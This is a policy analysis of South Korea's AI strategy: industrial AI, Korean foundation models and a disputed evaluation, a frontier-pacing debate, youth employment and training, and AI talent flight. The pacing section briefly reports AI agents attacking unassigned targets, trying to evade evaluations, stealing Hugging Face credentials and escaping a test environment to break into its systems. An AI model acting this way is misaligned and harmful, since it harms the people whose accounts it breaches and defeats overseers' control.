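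The government can build on its manufacturing alliance, M.AX, which had more than 1,000 participants from industry, universities and research institutes by November 2025. The Action Plan also provides for vouchers in 2026 to help small manufacturers pay for computing. But Ha gave no figures on how many workers the projects had recorded or what firms had gained, and membership of an alliance is not evidence that a factory works better. Useful evidence would be fewer defects, less downtime or shorter training for new staff, reported separately for small firms.

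Experts at a forum in May 2026 judged that the government's first year of AI policy had prepared the country well. But they said that growth had centred on large companies and memory chips, and should now spread to smaller firms, according to 박 (2026), in *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*.

In his August answer, Ha also did not say how factory workers would be fairly compensated when their skills became training data. He spoke only of preserving and using their knowledge, although he said that writers and other copyright holders should share in the gains from AI through licences and revenue sharing. A firm that can keep a retiring welder's expertise in a model benefits, but the welder may get nothing.

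### Ha's case for Korean models

Ha argues that Korea should build its own models mainly because foreign governments can cut off access to models made in their countries. He cited the US export control in June 2026 on the American company Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He expects more of them as models become better at hacking. He also argues that firms in almost every industry will depend on AI, so a country with less access to it will fall behind in almost every industry.

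The June control shows that the risk is real. Whether it extends to "almost every industry" is less certain, because that depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best one still available. A cyber-defence team could be badly exposed without the strongest model, while a shipyard planning its deliveries might manage with last year's. Korean models also have to be close to the frontier to fill the gap, and most of the chips that train them come from Nvidia, an American company. Ha recognised the danger of relying entirely on one chip supplier and wants to use more Korean chips. Until that happens, if South Korea lost access to American models, it could lose American chips as well.

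Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, made a narrower case for Korean models at a Korea Times discussion in October. He said South Korea should keep its own models even if they struggle to compete, because it should not rely fully on foreign ones for national security, chip design or cybersecurity. He noted that Samsung Electronics uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic but also has its own small model, Gauss, to keep sensitive designs from leaking. This argument is easier to defend than Ha's because it doesn't require South Korea to catch up with the leaders, and it justifies much less spending.

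Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the small Reform Party, argued at the same event that the government had its priorities wrong. He wanted each ministry to build an "ontology", a structured map that AI can use to see what data the ministry has and how they are related. He said the government had instead handed out budgets without such a plan, and officials could think of nothing to do but buy more GPUs. He also opposed making free chatbots the focus of policy.

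Lee gave an example from his own office, where staff organised data on 1.05 million products and 2.8 million orders from the state procurement agency, then used an AI program to look for anomalies. They found signs of possible misuse involving 562.8 billion won, including power strips that public bodies had bought for 200,000 won instead of the usual 60,000, according to Nam (2026), in *[ROUNDTABLE] Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end with developing models*. The total is more than twice the proposed 2027 budget for AI for Everyone. The losses have not been proven, and the state may recover little of the money. Still, the project produced a result that the public can understand, which the data pipeline has yet to do.

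The two approaches can support each other, because well-organised data would make Korean models more useful too. Ha himself said in September that Korean industry needed to apply AI faster. But the approaches compete for engineers and money. Lee has the better argument for most ministries, because they can begin organising their data now and the work will still be useful whichever model they use later. Ha's and Lim's argument is stronger for defence and security agencies, which can't send their data abroad.

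### The dispute over the foundation model project

The main programme for building Korean models is the independent foundation model project. On 18 August 2026 the science ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the project's second evaluation and that Motif Technologies, a startup, had not. Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) counted for 40 points, experts' judgements for 35 and users' ratings for 25.

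Motif objected to its elimination. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside ranking, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The company asked the ministry to publish detailed scores and criteria. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days. That evening the ministry released the overall scores: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

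The scoring helps explain how a company could do so well on an outside index and still come last. The gap between the best and worst teams was 4.0 points on the benchmarks and 5.0 on users' ratings, as 안 reported in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (2026). A team could therefore lose more by coming last with users than it gained by coming first on the benchmarks, although the benchmarks officially carried far more weight. Motif missed the next round by 3.2 points.

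The result may still be right, because people may dislike using a model that does well on tests, and a project that supplies a national chatbot should care about that. But the ministry needs to explain why its users' judgments differed from the benchmark results, particularly as KT has chosen Motif's models for AI for Everyone, the national service, even though Motif was apparently not good enough for the national model competition.

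On 31 August, Ha said it was time to ask whether the project's approach was still valid, and that the review should cover both technical excellence and the spread of the technology into industry. On 8 September, he said that both the first and second evaluations had shortcomings. He promised that the ministry and the committee's experts would improve the methods, the criteria and the way the project runs (안).

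His past ties to Upstage, one of the three surviving teams, make his role in the reform delicate. A published rule on when he must step aside would help protect the new evaluation from the suspicion that surrounded the old one.

### Whether to slow down

In September the debate over Korean models overlapped with a larger one about the pace of AI development. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and that AI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack or tried to get around their evaluations. He said slower progress at the frontier would give safety measures time to catch up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were opposed or sceptical.

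전자신문's *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), an opinion piece by Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University, describes two of the incidents behind the alarm. In May, agents in an OpenAI security test stole the login details of people who use Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and entered their accounts. In July, several agents escaped a test environment's controls and broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

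Bae rejected a slowdown for South Korea in a post on 16 September. He wrote that a leader that slows down is in a very different position from a country still catching up, and that AI needed "speed responsibility", meaning fast development with working brakes. The committee adopted the phrase at a seminar on 1 October.

In a video message to the seminar, Ha accepted that the risks were growing and said that South Korea should develop frontier AI alongside the means to evaluate it. He argued that to have a voice in safety rules, "we have to be able to build it well" and have the power to influence others. He ranked the country's frontier capability about third in the world (김).

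Ha is right that a slowdown by South Korea alone would do little for global safety, because the systems that worry Amodei come from other countries. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University told inews24 that Korean models could not yet escape control and steal or destroy things. Technical skill also helps a government judge what foreign companies tell it about risk.

But Ha's argument about influence does not address Amodei's argument about time. If safety work is already behind AI development, advancing both at the same pace keeps it behind. Lee Jung-soo, who runs the language-data company Flitto, said that testing had fallen far behind development and that any time gained should be used to improve testing. Some kinds of influence also do not require a frontier model. A country with skilled evaluators and access to foreign models could contribute a good deal to safety rules, though it would depend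 on others for that access.

Some of Ha's allies would also develop advanced AI before safeguards. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, told the seminar that South Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and then consider safeguards and a slower pace in line with global trends, 서 reported. Amodei warns against this sequence, and it conflicts with Ha's promise to build AI and safeguards together. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety centre at Soongsil University, said existing rules were already inadequate for frontier AI because they classify systems by field of use or computing power, while the models' abilities are becoming broader and harder to predict.

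The committee's stated answer is to make testing and control advance faster than development, according to *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (박, 2026). This would address much of Amodei's concern if the government paid for it, but safety technology would get a tiny share of the science ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027.

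## Jobs, training and keeping AI talent in Korea

On 1 December 2026, Ha proposed that the government train young AI workers inside the industrial AI projects it already funds. He told a conference of venture companies in Seoul that AI now does much of the work that firms used to give new recruits, so they hire fewer young people. Young people then can't get the experience that employers want, and Ha thinks the state should provide it, 김 reported.

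### Training people on real projects

Ha wants to attach AI training to projects that bring AI into firms. Five ministries would take part: education and labour, which fund the training, and science, industry and small business, which fund the projects. Trainees would look for a problem in a firm's operations, prepare the data and write the software. They would then test it on site, improve it after feedback and help to run it. A course would last six months or a year.

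Ha expects this to help both firms that can't find AI specialists and young people who can't find work. Kim Tae-soo, who runs the AI company Mobigen, told the same conference that good developers had become easier to hire in 2026. His company had hired more people than one of its large corporate clients did in its open recruitment. If his experience is typical, programmers are no longer scarce, but AI companies lack people who also understand how a factory, a bank or a power company works.

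Kim wanted the state to train "forward-deployed engineers", who work at a customer's site and adapt AI to its business. He also asked for help with the cost of hiring them and sending them to customers. Ha agreed that his courses could prepare young people for this job, which is a good reason to prefer those courses to more classroom teaching in programming.

Ko Pyeong-seok, head of the software company Exem, was more concerned about what happens after a firm installs AI. He said a system takes eight months or a year to build but has to be run for many years, and projects stop when nobody is there to run them. He wanted the government to track use and results for at least three years, and to give young people in the regions the job of running the systems. Ha's courses would end at about the same time as a typical building project. If the firm then can't afford to run the system, the trainee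 leaves with experience but no job. Ha did suggest shared technical support for firms that can't afford their own operators, which could employ some of the trainees.

He did not say how many places there would be, what trainees would be paid, or what share of them firms would have to hire. He plans to use existing programmes first, add new money where they fall short, and perhaps seek more in a supplementary budget in 2027. There should be many projects to choose from. The government has proposed 21.3 trillion won for AI in 2027, up from 10.1 trillion in 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 사업과 청년 취업 연계…'청년 도약 TF' 가동*.

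Ha's youth task force first met on 4 December and has yet to draw up concrete measures. Job-seekers at the meeting asked for more chances to work in industry after training, and for project work to be recognised as career experience. The second request is crucial because the scheme fails if employers treat a year on a project as just another course. The terms for firms also matter, because a firm that can use state-funded trainees at no cost has less reason to hire a junior employee.

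The idea of linking the programmes predates the proposal. The Korea AI Action Plan found that nearly every ministry was running its own AI training, with overlapping courses and different rules for universities. It gave the committee until the end of June 2026 to work out how to combine or coordinate the programmes. Five months after that deadline, Ha was still discussing the links with officials from the five ministries.

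### How Ha's emphasis has changed

Ha said little about jobs in his interviews as AI secretary. In August 2025 he said that South Korea had three to five years to become one of the world's top three AI countries. That December he described the draft Action Plan to The Asia Business Daily as a way to strengthen competitiveness. The plan included talent alongside data centres and chips. When he became vice chair in August 2026, his three priorities did not include employment, although he wanted AI to benefit every generation.

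By December he was calling young people the generation with the most reason to feel threatened. On the 4th he said that AI should bring them opportunity instead of anxiety, and called this an important task for the committee. His emphasis has shifted, but he hasn't withdrawn any earlier view. He now says openly that AI is reducing entry-level hiring, but still wants firms to adopt it faster. These positions are consistent only if building and running AI systems creates enough new jobs to replace the junior work that the systems take over, and Ha has offered no estimate of whether it will.

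Ha has said little about older workers who lose their jobs. Kim Tae-soo asked for AI retraining for experienced middle-aged staff, but Ha's reported reply was about young people. His plan to record skilled workers' tacit knowledge would preserve that knowledge but not necessarily teach the workers new skills. He has spoken of using public money for training and has not asked employers to contribute.

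### How much of the problem comes from AI

In August 2026, 44.1% of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 had a job, down one percentage point from a year earlier. *PM says youth unemployment driven by AI* (Son, 2026) reports that this employment rate had fallen year on year for 28 months in a row, and the number of young people in work for 46.

The number of young workers began to fall in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that month, so generative AI can't have started the decline. The shrinking population of young Koreans is a more likely cause. The employment rate, which accounts for population, began to fall in May 2024. By then AI could have contributed, but so could several other factors.

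Prime Minister Han Seong-sook told the National Assembly on 11 September that both AI and companies' preference for experienced workers had reduced the hiring of young graduates. In June, a government jobs task force had attributed the decline to changes in population and industry, the habit of hiring experienced people as vacancies arise, and the war in the Middle East.

The finance ministry said in August that young people had lost 211,000 jobs in three years, 98.6% of them in industries highly exposed to AI, according to 김 (2026), in *청년 일자리에 43조 투입...공공 절반은 한시직·민간은 보조금 유인*. The numbers match those in *AI 확산과 청년고용 위축* ("The spread of AI and the contraction of youth employment"), a Bank of Korea study from October 2025 that compared employment by age and industry between July 2022 and July 2025. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, 146,000 of them in the highly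 exposed industries.

The economists attribute this to AI's ability to do the routine, textbook work of junior staff while making experienced staff more productive. The pattern fits this well, since less exposed industries lost only about 3,000 young workers. They should have lost many if the falling number of young people were the only cause.

But the study compares industries, so it can't show that AI caused any particular loss. Software companies are among the most exposed employers, but they had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some cuts would probably have come anyway. The 98.6% figure describes where the jobs disappeared, not the share that AI destroyed.

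Hong (2024), discussing *The Labor Market Impacts of AI Technology* at a seminar of the Korea Development Institute and Brookings, summarised a study from before most firms used generative AI. It found little effect on Korean employment overall but a fall among people aged 15 to 29. Hong also warned that estimates based on technical ability can exaggerate the effect, because using a technology to do a job may not be worth the cost.

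The same caution applies to *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, a paper by Chang, a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute. Generative AI could assist 15.9% of Korean workers and automate the jobs of 9.8%, according to Chang. On those figures, AI should change more jobs than it eliminates. Already, 51.8% of Korean workers have used generative AI for work, about twice the American share.

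Firms can also cut junior hiring without eliminating any existing job, if AI takes over the tasks they used to give beginners. In the OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market*, 56.5% of Korean firms that had adopted AI said it had replaced specific tasks within jobs. Graduates would find fewer openings as a result, but official figures on dismissals would not show the change.

Bang Hyung-jun, also of the Korea Labor Institute, argued in July 2026 that replacing labour is not necessarily bad for a country whose working-age population is shrinking fast. That is reasonable for the economy over several decades, but less help to someone who is 25 now. Today's beginners would also have to replace experienced workers who retire.

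Ha is probably right that AI is reducing entry-level hiring, especially in software. But the evidence does not show that AI causes most youth unemployment, and a programme that teaches AI skills can do little about the other causes.

### What the training figures count

Labour minister Kim Young-hoon told a National Assembly committee on 12 August that 196,000 people had taken part in AI job training in the first half of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. He did not say how many finished or found work. Some participants may already have had jobs, and others may have dropped out or taken more than one course. Even a high employment rate among graduates would be weak evidence that the training worked, because motivated people often find work without it. To measure the effect, the ministry would have to compare participants' employment six or twelve months later with that of similar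 people who did not take a course.

The government's targets have the same weakness. In July it promised AI job training for more than a million people by 2030. Jeong Seong-hun, economics editor of the news agency Newspim, discussed the pledge in a column arguing that a young person's first job would be the first test of an AI power. At the pace of early 2026, the ministry would reach a million in about two and a half years. The Action Plan is aimed at the roughly 20 million people who work across all industries. It calls for online courses, academic credit and incentives for firms that retrain their staff.

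Targets for young specialists have grown quickly. In June the government planned to train just over 1,000 people in agentic AI during the rest of the year and match them with employers (오, *구윤철 "에이전틱 AI 인력 1000명 양성...청년일자리 대책 마련*, 2026). On 14 July it announced a target of 200,000 young specialists in chips and AI by 2030 (최, *성장률 올리고 고용 전망 낮춘 정부… "2030년 청년 일자리 20만개 창출*, 2026). Six weeks later the target was 300,000, though for a wider range of advanced industries (서울신문, *첨단산업 청년 인력 30만명 양성…2030년까지 일자리 20만개 창출*, 2026).

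The government's August plan calls for 200,000 new jobs by 2030, half of them public and half private, along with 100,000 young entrepreneurs. Many of the public jobs are temporary, such as internships and work collecting unpaid taxes, and may disappear when their funding ends. To create the private jobs, the government will raise its maximum hiring subsidy from 7.2 million to 18 million won per young worker. The new maximum is about a third of what an average worker in their twenties earns in two years at a small firm. Some of the money will go to firms that would have hired the same people anyway.

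The plan does less about the pay gap between large and smaller employers. Workers in their twenties earn an average of 3.51 million won a month at large firms and 2.30 million at small and mid-sized ones. Ha's scheme would probably place many trainees at the smaller firms, where the need for AI specialists is greatest. Trainees who become good at the work will have a strong reason to leave for a large company, which would benefit them but leave the smaller firm short of staff again.

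Employers and unions disagree about who should control how AI changes work. Kim Chang-beom, vice chairman of the Federation of Korean Industries, said in July 2026 that companies could hardly lead in AI while a rigid labour market from the industrial era held them back. The federation wants a new employment model that raises productivity and keeps employment stable. Unions want a say before the technology arrives. In January, Hyundai Motor's union said it would not allow a single new robot into the workplace without an agreement between labour and management.

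According to the labour minister, the government, employers and unions had begun talks on youth jobs and the AI transition by August. Ha's proposal helps people enter firms but avoids the main dispute, which is how freely those firms may replace their existing workers.

### Why AI researchers leave

South Korea also loses some of its most skilled AI workers to other countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the country's net AI talent migration for 2024 at minus 0.36 per 10,000 LinkedIn members there. LinkedIn calculates this by finding members with AI skills or AI jobs whose profiles show a change of country, then subtracting departures from arrivals.

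A negative number means more people left than came. The loss looks small, but the measure counts a recent graduate and the head of a laboratory equally, and LinkedIn is much less popular in South Korea than in the United States. The figure is therefore better evidence that South Korea is losing talent than of how much harm the loss does.

The Action Plan also describes a continuing net outflow of talent and explains it in more detail than Ha has in his main statements as vice chair. According to the plan, professors and researchers leave for better research conditions, less hierarchical workplaces, higher pay and their children's education. Foreign researchers stay away because of complicated visas, uniform pay scales, the language barrier, and problems with housing and schools. Many foreign students who earn degrees in Korea also leave because they struggle to find work and settle.

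Ha has spoken about pay mostly when discussing his own career. When the president's office offered him the AI secretary's job in 2025, he worried about giving up his salary and stock options at Naver, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo Shares Thoughts on Joining the Presidential Office*. He decided that the value he could create for the country outweighed them, and thought about whether his son would grow up in "a country of opportunity". He later joked that he could no longer get a raise by complaining to his boss. His choice suggests that important work can make up for lower pay, at least for someone who has already succeeded in industry. A new PhD graduate with an offer from an American laboratory may choose differently, particularly if it also has more chips and harder problems to work on.

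The Action Plan adopted versions of two proposals from Ha's book: more AI chips and a national superintelligence institute. The science ministry is to obtain at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028. It was also due to set up the institute, with special support for top researchers, by the end of 2026.

The plan proposes easier visas and citizenship for foreign researchers, along with better pay, research funding and freedom to choose projects. It would use two visa routes, Top-Tier and K-STAR, to keep foreigners who earn doctorates in Korea. Other measures are meant to prevent interruptions to Korean researchers' careers. Some men can already do their military service as researchers at approved institutions, and the plan would favour AI specialists and approve more institutions from 2027. The science ministry had until June 2026 to design support for researchers who take time out to have and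 raise children.

The plan's stated aim is for South Korea to attract more AI talent than it loses. The main recommendation required a strategy by the end of March 2026, but it set no year for reaching that aim and no target for how many researchers to recruit or keep. A more useful measure than visa approvals would be the share of each year's AI doctoral graduates, Korean and foreign, who still work in the country three or five years later. Visa approvals would be easy to count, but they would not show whether the researchers stayed.
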